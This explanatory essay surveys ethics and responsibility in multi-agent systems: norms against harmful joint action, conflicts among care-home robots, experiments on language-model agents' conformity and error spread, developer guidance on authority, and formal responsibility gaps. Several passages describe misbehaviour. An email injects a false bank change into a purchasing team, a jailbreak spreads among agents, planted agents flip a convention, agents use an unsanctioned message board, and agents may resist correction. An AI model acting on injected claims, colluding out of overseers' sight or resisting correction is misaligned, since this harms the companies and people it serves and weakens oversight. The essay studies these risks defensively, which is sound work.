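A law is "useful" if the bad outcome cannot happen while everyone obeys it. The first two laws are useful, and the second leaves the factories much more freedom. The next two are only "gap-free", which means that whenever the fish die, at least one factory either broke the law or had a lawful way to save them by itself. Suppose the law's only rule is that A must not dump on day 1, and all three factories dump on day 2. B and C could each have dumped on day 1 instead, which was certain to be safe as long as A obeyed, so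 both are responsible.

Shi and Naumov see gap-free laws as a way to leave room for coordination. The factories can negotiate a schedule that suits their production, and B or C can fall back on day 1 if the talks fail. But the table shows that if the factories choose at random instead of coordinating, the weakest gap-free law leaves the fish exactly as likely to die as no law. That law guarantees that somebody is to blame, which helps the fish only if the prospect of blame changes what the factories do. With machines, the designers can make the safe choice automatic by having factory B's controller select day 1 whenever no agreement has arrived by a deadline.

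The method lists every bad combination of actions and forbids at least one action in each. Suppose each of the three braking cars can brake either fully or at 5 m/s², the gaps are 12 and 10 metres, and the leading car must brake fully to avoid the child. The only safe combination of the eight is then for cars 1 and 3 to brake fully and car 2 to brake at 5 m/s². Three prohibitions are enough to rule out the other seven.

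Yet the definition would also be satisfied by two prohibitions that forbid car 1 to brake either fully or gently. No combination would then be lawful, so no lawful combination could be bad. Shi and Naumov recognise that some useful laws permit nothing, so they start with a law that leaves every agent a workable default action and then remove prohibitions for as long as the law stays useful. For the cars, this procedure keeps the sensible law with three prohibitions.

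Finding the law with the fewest prohibitions is NP-hard. With *n* machines, fast approximate methods guarantee only that the law has at most *n* times as many prohibitions as necessary, and Shi and Naumov show that probably no fast method can guarantee better. Checking whether a proposed law blocks every bad combination is quick once the combinations are listed, but the list can be very long when there are many machines. The model assumes that all the machines act once, at the same moment, and it leaves out incentives.

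*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2020) sets out a broader research programme. As Frasheri and colleagues summarise it, researchers should model ethical principles and support decisions based on them, analyse and verify whole systems, and elicit the ethics through negotiation between agents and people or organisations. The factory example lacks elicitation, since it assumes that everybody already agrees that the fish should live.

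### When machines with different ethics must act together

In *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, an early paper from the ETHICAA project, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) observe that ethical conflicts can arise inside one agent, between an agent and the principles of its system, between an agent and a person, or among several agents. They hold that no single way of managing such conflicts is right. The agents might delay the decision, look for more information, give up some goals or hand the decision to somebody else. These are sensible first steps if there is time, but the group may eventually have to act.

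Frasheri and colleagues mention a medicine shortage in their care home and leave open which residents should have priority. Suppose the home has six doses. Mrs Ito, the sickest resident, needs four, and three other residents need two each. The home's three robots come from different makers and have different policies. The first would treat as many residents as possible. The second would treat the sickest first, then give the remaining doses to one of the others at random. The third would draw names in random order and treat each resident in turn if enough doses remain.

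| Policy | Mrs Ito's chance of treatment | Each other resident's chance | Average number treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the most residents | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| Sickest first | 100% | 33% | 2 |
| Lottery | 50% | 67% | 2.5 |

Under voting, each robot ranks its own policy first, but the two robots with opposite views both rank the lottery second. The lottery therefore wins as a seemingly fair compromise, beating either alternative by two votes to one. If the home then buys two more robots from the maker whose policy is to treat the most residents, that policy has three votes out of five, and Mrs Ito's chance of treatment falls from a half to zero, although no medical fact has changed. Voting harms whoever the majority is willing to sacrifice, and when machines vote, the majority may reflect only which company sold the most robots. Giving one vote to each policy, or to each affected person's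 representative, would prevent this.

Negotiation lets the robots trade, perhaps by giving Mrs Ito priority today and the others priority at the next delivery. But Frasheri and colleagues point out that if the parties never agree, no patient gets the medicine. A robot willing to let the talks fail can exploit this, because the others will give way rather than leave everyone untreated. Residents lose out if their robots put the most weight on reaching an agreement.

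Game theory offers some ways to limit such losses when the parties can divide a benefit among themselves. Boissier and colleagues compare two. The "least core" minimizes the largest sacrifice any agent makes, but some agents may still have the power to force sacrifices on the rest. The "nucleolus" also reduces each of the other sacrifices in turn, which Boissier and colleagues consider fairer.

A designated leader can decide quickly, and investigators know whom to ask afterwards, but people whose interests the leader neglects lose out. Belloni and colleagues imagine a failing drone that must crash either on an outpost where its human operator's relatives are staying or on a small village. The operator can overrule the drone, which may not know about the relatives, and the villagers have no say. A group with a leader also needs a deputy and a rule for when the deputy takes over, since the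 leader may be unreachable.

A shared minimum is a set of prohibitions that every agent accepts, with each free to follow its own policy otherwise. In the care home, the makers might agree never to exceed a safe dose and never to waste medicine during a shortage. This helps, but all three policies satisfy it, so the robots still have to choose between them. If every maker must consent, the least demanding maker determines how strict the minimum is, and people who need more protection don't get it. Agents with stricter principles also have to work with agents whose behaviour they think is wrong. In an ETHICAA example, Friar Tuck believes that all stealing is immoral, but joins Robin's Merry Men, who object only to stealing from the poor. He can keep to his principles by taking part only in the giving, but his companions will still rob people.

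The best arrangement for the care home is probably a shared minimum with a doctor as leader. Under the minimum, even the doctor can't order something that everyone considers dangerous, and the choice between residents can wait long enough for a person to make it. The three cars have no time to vote, negotiate or ask a person, so their makers must agree on a braking rule before the cars travel close together. A car whose maker rejects the rule could still use the road, but it should keep a gap long enough to stop safely without the other cars' cooperation.

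### Results of the four tests

The table applies the four tests to the designs as their authors describe them.

| | Joint action | Faulty messages | Changes of autonomy | Traceable responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical judgement and trust | Partial; judges other agents, but one action at a time | Partial; lowers trust after bad conduct, but an honest agent can pass on a falsehood | Partial; can judge an agent by the duties of its current role, but has no rule for the change of role | Partial; rules and rankings are explicit, but a trust score hides the reasons |
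| Caesar | Partial; structures the group's decision, but leaves open how to merge conflicting ethics | Mostly passes in design; checks clearance and trust, but its simulation omitted both | Mostly passes; agents can change level and role, but may resist correction by people | Mostly passes if developers log each layer and sign each request |
| Norms enforced by the environment | Passes for every bad combination that the designers have listed | Passes if obeying the norm requires no messages; otherwise the environment can be deceived too | Partial; prohibitions still apply after a lost link, but may not suit the new situation | Mostly passes; identifies which agent broke a rule, but not which person answers for it |

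All three designs handle joint action better than the single-agent frameworks do, and norms handle it best. Norms also depend least on communication. A factory whose norms specify the forbidden days needs no messages from the other factories, whereas an agent that relies on trust must keep observing the other agents. Of the three, only Caesar was designed around changes of autonomy.

The designs also work together. The operator could use norms to forbid the worst combinations and Caesar's checks to decide which requests to accept within those limits. Agents could then use trust scores to help choose partners for work where a mistake is tolerable.

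### Who writes the rules

Critics could object that none of this makes a group of machines ethical, because it only moves the choice of values to whoever writes the rules. In ETHICAA's design, somebody ranks the principles and chooses 0.75 as the score for good conduct. In Caesar's care home, the robot's vendor supplies the default settings and an administrator adjusts them. In the factory example, the local government decides that fish deaths are the outcome to prevent. Even the aim of having as few prohibitions as possible is a value, which Shi and Naumov defend by citing liberal philosophers such as Hayek and Nozick. A community downstream might prefer a wide margin of safety to the factories' freedom.

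The objection is right about where the values come from, but it applies equally to single machines, whose designers choose how much weight to give each road user's risk. Group rules let people read and challenge one common text instead of trying to discover what each manufacturer has put into its software. They also reveal conflicts early, because makers who must agree on a rule for a medicine shortage will find any disagreement before a resident falls ill.

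Still, a common rule concentrates power, because a bad norm affects every machine in the system and not just those of one manufacturer. The people it harms may not be among the agents that the designers modelled. The factory example, for instance, does not include the people who eat the fish. A specification should therefore name whoever wrote each norm, ranking and threshold, and record which affected people they consulted. It should also give outsiders a way to demand changes and set a deadline for answering them.

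## What happens when language-model agents communicate

A language-model agent's replies depend on its training and on whatever text it has just received, so its designers cannot list its possible actions in advance, as the designers of a factory controller can. Most research on language models' moral behaviour has tested one model at a time. A company that wants to use several together has to ask whether a model that behaves acceptably alone still does so in a group.

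Experiments since 2024 suggest that messages between language-model agents can shift their moral judgements, spread errors and help them cooperate. Each effect requires different precautions.

### Messages and cooperation

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a game in which language-model agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each month the agents decide how much to take and then talk freely. The game lasts 12 months unless the resource collapses first.

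To see why restraint matters, suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after each month's catch then doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If together they always take 20% more than the lake can replace, the stock falls by a fifth every month, and only about 7 tonnes remain after a year.

In experiments by Piatti and colleagues, all but the most powerful models of 2024 failed to sustain a shared resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%. Without communication, the agents overused the resource by 22%. Communication therefore helped, but it did not make cooperation reliable.

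A prompt change based on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way, also helped, extending survival by four months. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the added text stated that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. This gave the agents the sustainable limit as well as the moral principle, and knowing the limit may have contributed as much to the improvement as the principle did.

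The 2024 survival rates are now mainly of historical interest. The reproducibility study found that large models could cooperate sustainably with or without the extra prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the game with later models, including GPT-4.1, to study how assigned relationships affect agents. Every agent in a team uses the same model, so differences in ability cannot explain why one agent leads or exploits the rest.

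In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) put agents in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers who can hunt together, share food, rob one another and have children. Some agents care only about themselves, some about their kin, some about anyone who returns the concern, and some about everybody. Over 20 runs in four settings, the last two types survived most consistently and the selfish agents did badly. But the type that did best varied with how hard it was to judge other agents' morals. One setting halved the rounds of communication before each action from two to one. The experiment is weak evidence about the models' own morals, because the prompts assigned each agent its moral type.

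### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also reach agreement without a common goal or a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five games but were not told that they belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, while the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer.

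Populations choosing between the letters Q and M also settled on one more often than the other, even though none of the four models had a statistically significant preference on its first move. The results for Llama 3.1 suggest how this happens. An agent almost always kept a letter that had just matched and almost always switched after a mismatch. By the third game, however, an agent that had failed to match with M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Repeated over many games, such differences pushed the population towards M.

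Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment (whether a model's behaviour fits human values) in groups as well as individually. This seems right, although testers can partly detect the bias in a single agent. The bias lies in how the agent reacts to past games, so testing only its first move would not reveal it. Testers could instead give the agent invented histories. This would take much less computation than running whole populations, but it would work only if they thought of the right histories.

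They then added agents that always used the letter the population had rejected. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (about one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. A single stubborn or malicious agent could therefore be enough to change a convention in some populations.

A preference for M is harmless, but a large group of purchasing agents might come to treat "confirmed" as meaning "another agent has mentioned it", even though nobody wrote that rule.

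### Messages and moral judgement

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The models rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each group discussed a dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, and each agent then gave a private rating.

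Groups of models were more willing than single models to accept direct, personal harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds of a group giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times those of a model alone. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many. The shift was largest in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, while GPT-4.1's was significant only in groups of three.

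The cause of the shift is less certain. Groups had six rounds of discussion and an instruction to seek agreement, while a model alone had neither, so longer deliberation might explain part of the shift. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models became more impartial between people, and they report an increase in impartiality when they pool the models, but the separate estimates are negative for five of the six. Tolerance of direct harm rose more consistently, with significant increases in five of the six models.

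Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, dealt with one of these problems by telling every model that it belonged to a group, even when they tested it alone. They asked groups of six agents, built on small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate 90 moral statements. For most models, the answers given alone did not reliably predict the answers given after four rounds of discussion. The groups' ratings tended to move towards the ends of the scale.

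Another model classified the reasons agents gave for their answers. It attributed agreement to peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude, but only 0.2% of those from Gemini. In groups with a supervising agent, the share attributed to peer pressure was 28.5% when the supervisor only sought agreement and 43.9% when it tried to talk the agents out of their first answers. The agents rarely cited deference to the supervisor. A bad supervisor may therefore do harm by increasing peer pressure among the other agents.

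These figures describe what agents wrote, which may not be why they changed their answers. The prompt also invited them to adopt another agent's answer if its reasoning was stronger, so some of the agreement may have been sensible. The questionnaire is also not very reliable. One statement says that people in a survival emergency have a duty to share food equally with a stranger. The reversed version says they have a duty to put their own supply first, and its scoring is reversed to match. Consistent answers should score the same on both, but most models' scores shifted substantially on questions about harm, both alone and in groups.

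The order in which models answer can matter as much as the choice of model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked models to assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum. The models either answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers, or took turns.

| How GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered | Disputes on which they agreed in the first round |
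|---|---|
| At the same time | 66% |
| Claude first, then GPT-4.1 | Nearly 90% |
| GPT-4.1 first, then Claude | About 40% |

When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When it answered after another model, it was the most conformist of the three. A reviewer who had seen only one arrangement would have misjudged how GPT-4.1 behaves in the other.

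Changing the instructions altered how often models revised their verdicts, but GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible when the models answered simultaneously. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once and note that newer models have already surpassed the ones they used. The disputes the models debated have no agreed correct answer, so the results show that verdicts depend on the order of speaking, but not which order gives better verdicts.

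When a question has a correct answer, collecting the agents' first verdicts separately can make the majority more accurate. Suppose three agents check whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases. If the second and third agents copy the first, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as for a single agent. The advantage will be smaller with copies of one model, because they tend to make errors on the same cases.

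### Messages and error

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examines how the links between agents affect the spread of one agent's mistake. It takes 500 questions that a group had answered correctly, makes one agent give a wrong answer, and measures how often the group's final answer becomes wrong. This happened most often when every agent was linked to every other. Removing links until only a chain remained reduced the effect by up to 19%.

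This result does not justify arranging every team in a chain. The group had already answered all 500 questions correctly, so the test could measure how links spread a mistake but not how they help agents correct one. In the purchasing team, which is also a chain, correct information has no second route to the paying agent.

Moderately sparse networks may suppress errors while preserving useful information. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which they did, but points out that removing links usually also reduces the total number of messages. Unless researchers hold that number fixed, they can't tell whether the change in network structure or the drop in messages made the difference. The paper also cites a demonstration called Agent Smith, in which a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, spread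 like an infection among agents that met in random pairs.

Mistakes may also become harder to remove over time, an effect that *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls "consensus inertia". Once agents have accepted a false claim, they build plans, code and checks on it, and a later correction conflicts with that work. Correcting a falsehood at step 2 resulted in an average of 1.0 polluted rounds of work, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because they include faulty material produced before the correction. A later correction will nearly always score worse, even if the agents accept it at once. The success rate of late corrections would be a better measure.

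*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives some reason for caution about the size of the problem. It compares 260 configurations on six sets of tasks and estimates what predicts performance. The estimated effect of error amplification on performance was close to zero, and the uncertainty range included both harm and benefit. The increase in turns from coordination was much clearer. A single agent needed about 7 turns, a group with a central coordinator 28, and a group that combined central and direct communication 44.

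Removing messages in GovSim made the agents take more of the shared resource, but removing links in the network experiment limited the spread of a mistake. Whoever specifies a system should therefore not simply add or remove links. The content of messages also matters, because original evidence can expose an error that another agent's opinion would only reinforce.

### How far simulated games apply to deployed systems

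One objection is that the agents may have already encountered the games in training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the rules of the letter game and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Agents that settle on one letter may therefore be reproducing what their training data contained about such games.

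Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they questioned treated the game as having one opponent. If every agent had kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed. A memorised preference for established conventions also would not explain why a few agents that never changed their letter could overturn a convention. The reply is persuasive about the collective bias but cannot rule out some influence from training data.

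It makes little difference to a company using such agents whether a harmful behaviour is new or copied from a textbook. The source matters mainly for predicting when the behaviour will recur, since behaviour that depends on recognising a famous game may disappear when the agents are discussing bank details.

A larger difficulty is that most of these agents only gave ratings or verdicts. An agent that calls a harm acceptable in a questionnaire might refuse to cause it through a tool, or might cause one it called unacceptable. The groups were mostly small, and many of the models are now old. Deployed agents, by contrast, have tools and longer memories, and can find channels that nobody intended, such as the unsanctioned message board that METR described.

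The experiments therefore give good reason not to assume that a model will behave in a group as it does on its own. They give little indication of how often a particular company's agents will go wrong, which the company can learn only by testing them in the arrangement it plans to use.

### What developers tell their models about other agents

Developers' written guidance mostly concerns whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic's constitution (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three kinds of principals, or parties whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. An operator or user may be another AI agent, because these categories depend on a party's role rather than on what kind of entity it is. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information to consider. If a user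 shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should notice them but act on what the user wants.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with the company's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority unless someone higher in the chain grants it. A message from another agent that arrives as tool output is therefore also treated as information rather than an instruction by default.

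The constitution also gives guidance on groups of agents. When Claude directs other agents, it acts as their operator or user, and it treats what they send back as information rather than instructions. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that somebody approved the action, and check it when the consequences are serious. Claude should also resist pressure from other agents, including copies of itself, to take part in something harmful, and should tell a human if possible.

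That last instruction addresses the conformity that Erisken and colleagues measured. The experiments above cannot show whether it works, because the Claude models in them all came out before this document. The instruction is also difficult to follow well, since an agent that never changes its mind is as little use in a discussion as one that always does.

The purchasing fraud shows a gap in both documents. An email from the fraudster saying "pay this account today" has no authority, so the reading agent should not obey it. But the fraudster only needs to write that the supplier has changed banks. This is a factual claim, and both documents allow a model to use facts from outside sources. If the company has set up the comparing agent as the paying agent's user, the resulting order to pay comes from a legitimate principal.

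Neither document can fix this alone, because the company decides who counts as whose user. The company must also decide how much evidence an agent needs before acting on a fact. A workable rule would require every agent to pass on where a fact came from. The constitution's rule on relayed approvals applies the same principle to permissions.

### Delegation, identity and records

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., 2026) argues that when one party delegates a task to another, they need to settle not only how to divide the work but also what authority and responsibility pass with it, what limits apply and why each should trust the other. The paper recommends dividing a task until somebody can verify the result of each part. By this standard, "show that this account belongs to the supplier" is a better task to delegate than "pay the supplier", because the company can check the answer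 before paying.

They also want an agent that delegates a task to grant only the permissions the task requires. The reading agent, for instance, would not gain the power to change an account number just because the paying agent has it. This would limit the damage a deceived agent could do, but the checks take time and money.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes systems outside the agents that would connect an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and repair harm. One such system would tie an agent's identity to someone who can answer for it. Others would certify facts about an agent, report incidents, and reverse an agent's actions where possible. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), proposes identifiers, live monitoring, and activity logs.

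Identifying agents would also help with conformity. One fraudster may be running all ten agents that vouch for a supplier. If each identity could be traced to an owner, the paying agent could count owners instead of agents. Knowing the owners would also help expose a stubborn minority that one party had planted to change a convention. Since the agents may belong to different companies, Wang and colleagues suggest decentralised identifiers, which do not rely on one central register.

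A record is more useful if other agents can ask about it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want agents to take part in accountability by explaining their actions and demanding explanations from others. They adopt a three-stage process from public administration research. One party explains its conduct, the other questions the explanation, and the questioner reaches a judgement, which may include a penalty or a change in procedure.

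In the purchasing team, the paying agent could ask the comparing agent where the new account number came from, trace it through the reading agent to an email from an unfamiliar address, and refuse to continue. This works only if each agent has kept the relevant information, so agents have to decide what to preserve before anyone asks.

Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to take more care over goals for which it may face penalties. This expectation is less convincing for a language-model agent, which may have no stable interest in avoiding a penalty. Such an agent can also give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. Its explanation should therefore cite stored emails and records of tool use, which the questioner can inspect directly.

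### The four tests applied to the guidance

The table treats each document or proposal as a framework for a group of agents, although the two developers' documents mainly address one model at a time.

| | Joint action | Faulty messages | Changes of autonomy | Traceable responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Partial; tells a model not to follow a group into harm, but gives no way to compare combinations of actions | Partial; strong on false orders and relayed approvals, weaker on false facts | Partial; favours pausing before destructive actions, but the operator must plan for nobody answering | Partial; a model should answer for its own conduct, but the operator must connect it to a person |
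| OpenAI's Model Spec | Fails; ranks the instructions given to one model | Partial; denies outside text authority, but a false fact can still mislead | Partial; asks for an agreed scope of autonomy, but the parties must define it | Partial; the ranking helps show whose instruction prevailed if somebody keeps the messages |
| Tomašev and colleagues on delegation | Partial; defines each agent's part, but sound parts may combine badly | Mostly passes where somebody can verify each result | Mostly passes; allows for reassigning tasks as conditions change | Mostly passes if the parties record each transfer of authority |
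| Chan and colleagues on identity and records | Partial; helps detect joint harm, but does not say which combinations are acceptable | Partial; can establish who sent a message, but not whether it is true | Partial; can record a change, but does not say what should follow | Mostly passes if each identity leads to an accountable person or company |

Joint action remains the weakest point. Suppose a company's three purchasing agents each notice a shortage of the same spare part and, following their instructions, order it from different suppliers. All the instructions were authorized and all the messages were true, but the company now has three times what it needs, and another customer may have none. Someone has to set a shared limit, and neither developer can write one in advance for every business.

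The two documents influence how a model tends to behave but, unlike an enforced norm, cannot guarantee it. A company should therefore use them to understand what its agents will probably do with a message, and enforce its most important limits through the payment system. Both developers revise their documents, so the company should record in the specification which version it relies on, and repeat the group tests when the document or the model changes.

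## Assigning responsibility across the network

Logs and digital signatures can show which messages led to an accident, but people still have to decide who is responsible for it. They should decide before the system goes into service, because after an accident every company involved has a reason to blame another.

### Responsibility, blame and liability

Several recent papers by the computer scientist Pavel Naumov and his colleagues define responsibility narrowly. A party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented that outcome whatever everyone else did. Blame also requires a fault, such as carelessness. Legal liability is a duty to accept a penalty or pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that these ideas overlap and that people disagree about when someone is morally responsible.

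*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) applies the definition to a real accident. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow traffic light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was so heavy that its driver could not have avoided the collision once the car braked. The uncle could have avoided it by driving on, so by this definition only he was responsible. Yet he was trying to obey the law, and many people would blame the lorry driver for following too closely.

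The definition gives this odd answer because the model starts at the yellow light. If it started earlier, when the lorry driver chose a following distance, the driver could have prevented the collision too. Similarly, in the case of the three braking cars, a model that starts when the child runs out leaves out whoever set the gaps between the cars.

These papers cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for the idea behind their definition, but he described that idea in 1969 in order to attack it. Suppose a robotaxi will cross a junction after ten seconds whatever its supervisor replies, but the supervisor doesn't know this. A supervisor who approves a dangerous crossing without looking could not have prevented it, but still seems to deserve blame.

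Jiang and Naumov think responsibility for an accident should probably pass to a machine's owners and manufacturers when the machine is the party that could have prevented it. Porter (2021) argues for a similar view in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. She imagines a lifting robot in a care home that wrenches a resident's shoulders after he expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. Nobody foresaw this combination. Porter still attributes such a harm to the people who delegated the task to the machine, both those who used it on the spot and those who designed and approved it. She holds that they are also to blame if they were negligent or if the machine's purpose did not justify the risk.

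### Gaps and diffusion in a small decision tree

A responsibility gap occurs when no single party is responsible for an outcome. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several parties are responsible, so each can blame the others. Both can arise in a very simple system.

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a junction where the traffic lights have failed and asks a supervisor whether to cross. If the supervisor says no, the car waits. If the supervisor says yes, the car checks its own sensors and then crosses or waits.

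| Supervisor | Car | Result | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Has no choice | Waits | Nobody (gap) |
| Yes | Refuses | Waits | Car |
| Yes | Agrees | Crosses | Supervisor and car (diffusion) |

In the first row, the supervisor could not have guaranteed a crossing because the car might have refused. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, nobody is responsible for the delay.

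Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when a decision is yes-or-no and everyone knows what has already happened, the process has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. They call a party a dictator at some point in a decision if it can guarantee either result from there, whatever the others do. In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of the decision passes through a point where some party is a dictator. Any earlier choices that give one party this power count as the "election", even if nobody votes.

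A dictator closes the gap because that party could have forced the other result. The proof in the other direction starts from the earliest point at which anyone can force a result. Suppose the supervisor can force the car to wait at that point, but cannot force it to cross. The car can then end up waiting without the supervisor ever having had the power to make it cross. Nobody else could have forced a crossing after that point, because the supervisor could have blocked it, and nobody could force either result earlier. So nobody is responsible for the wait. To avoid a gap, whoever can first force one result must also be able to force the other.

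A dictator, meaning an agent who can decide the outcome alone, remains responsible after delegating the decision. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a university dean can make a decision or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can settle the vote alone, so none is responsible for the result. The dean is responsible because he or she could have decided either way.

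Diffusion is harder to avoid. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider parties who act in turn and know all the earlier choices. They prove that any such process without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and that with only two parties, one must be a dictator from the start.

The result for two parties follows from the one for elected dictatorships. Suppose the car moves first and can either decide for itself or pass the decision to the supervisor. If it passes the decision on, it shares responsibility for whatever the supervisor decides, because it could have kept the decision and so was a dictator from the start. If the car had no choice but to pass the decision on, the supervisor would be the dictator from the start. To avoid diffusion of responsibility, one of them must decide and the other must have no power over the result.

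Suppose a third party, the control room's routing software, assigns each junction to either the car or a supervisor, and whichever is assigned decides alone. The software cannot guarantee a crossing or a wait, so only the party that decides is responsible for the result. But under the definition, the software's owner is then not responsible even if the software sends every difficult junction to an exhausted supervisor.

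An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion of responsibility. In Naumov and Tao's model of American lawmaking, Congress counts as a dictator because it can pass a bill by overriding the president's veto. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because either could have made it law.

These results apply less neatly to real networks, where messages arrive late or not at all. Naumov and Tao imagine that Bob must pick one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have won by picking the other straw, but it would be unreasonable to hold him responsible for not doing so. They therefore hold a party responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome and knew how. Under this requirement, a process has no responsibility gaps if somebody always has the power to force either result and knows how to do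 so. Some other processes have no gaps either, so the two conditions no longer match exactly. They also fail to match exactly if there are three possible results, such as crossing, waiting and pulling over.

### Deciding in turn

The order in which parties act can change who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, imagine two factories beside a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant. It takes 15 kilograms to kill the fish, so either factory could kill them alone. The table shows who is responsible if the factories decide at the same time, and if factory A decides first and B knows A's choice.

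| Factory A | Factory B | Fish | Responsible if both decide at once | Responsible if A decides first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumps | Dumps | Die | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dumps | Does not dump | Die | Nobody | Nobody |
| Does not dump | Dumps | Die | Nobody | B |
| Does not dump | Does not dump | Live | – | – |

When the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish live, because the other may dump, so all three fatal outcomes are responsibility gaps. If A decides first and does not dump, B knows this and can save the fish by not dumping either, which closes one of the three gaps.

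The second row is still hard to accept because Factory A alone poisons the river, yet nobody is responsible, since A could not have been sure that B would hold back. Jiang and Naumov deal with this through second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. A is second-order responsible here because, if A had not dumped, B would have been responsible for any deaths.

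With more factories, the same reasoning may need more steps. If three factories, each with 20 kilograms, decide in turn whether to dump and the first one does, nobody has first- or second-order responsibility, but the first factory has third-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* parties each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*.

Second-order responsibility identifies the right factory, but on the indirect ground that A left nobody to blame. A's conduct was wrong because it killed the fish. Another definition in this literature, responsibility for "seeing to it" that something happens, covers the case more directly, because A's action guaranteed the deaths.

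One alternative is to hold a group responsible. Suppose the first of the three factories does not dump and the other two do. Those two could have saved the fish together, so they are responsible as a group, though each may blame the other. Under second-order responsibility, only the second factory is responsible, because by not dumping it would have left the third with a clear choice.

Designers can sometimes choose an order of decisions that closes responsibility gaps without causing diffusion. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified from a dance competition unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible because she can match either of them.

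But no order helps when a result needs two parties to agree, as with the robotaxi and its supervisor. If the car checks its sensors before the supervisor answers, the gap moves to the case where the car refuses. Large systems are also hard to check. Jiang and Naumov show that no efficient general method can find gaps or diffusion from a compact description of the rules, even if every party acts once in a fixed order. A reviewer can still check a small tree by hand.

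### Why clear responsibility is not enough

A system may deliberately avoid putting one person in charge of a decision, even though this can leave nobody responsible for the outcome. Naumov and Tao give the example of the American rule for launching Minuteman missiles, under which the president must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, but nobody is responsible if the missiles are not launched. Closing that gap would mean giving one person the power to guarantee a launch, which the rule exists to prevent.

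The same trade-off arises with robotaxis on a smaller scale. Suppose a supervisor wrongly approves one in every hundred unsafe crossings, and the car's check misses one in twenty of those. If these errors are independent, one unsafe crossing in 2,000 goes ahead. Giving the supervisor sole control would make responsibility clear, but it would also allow twenty times as many unsafe crossings.

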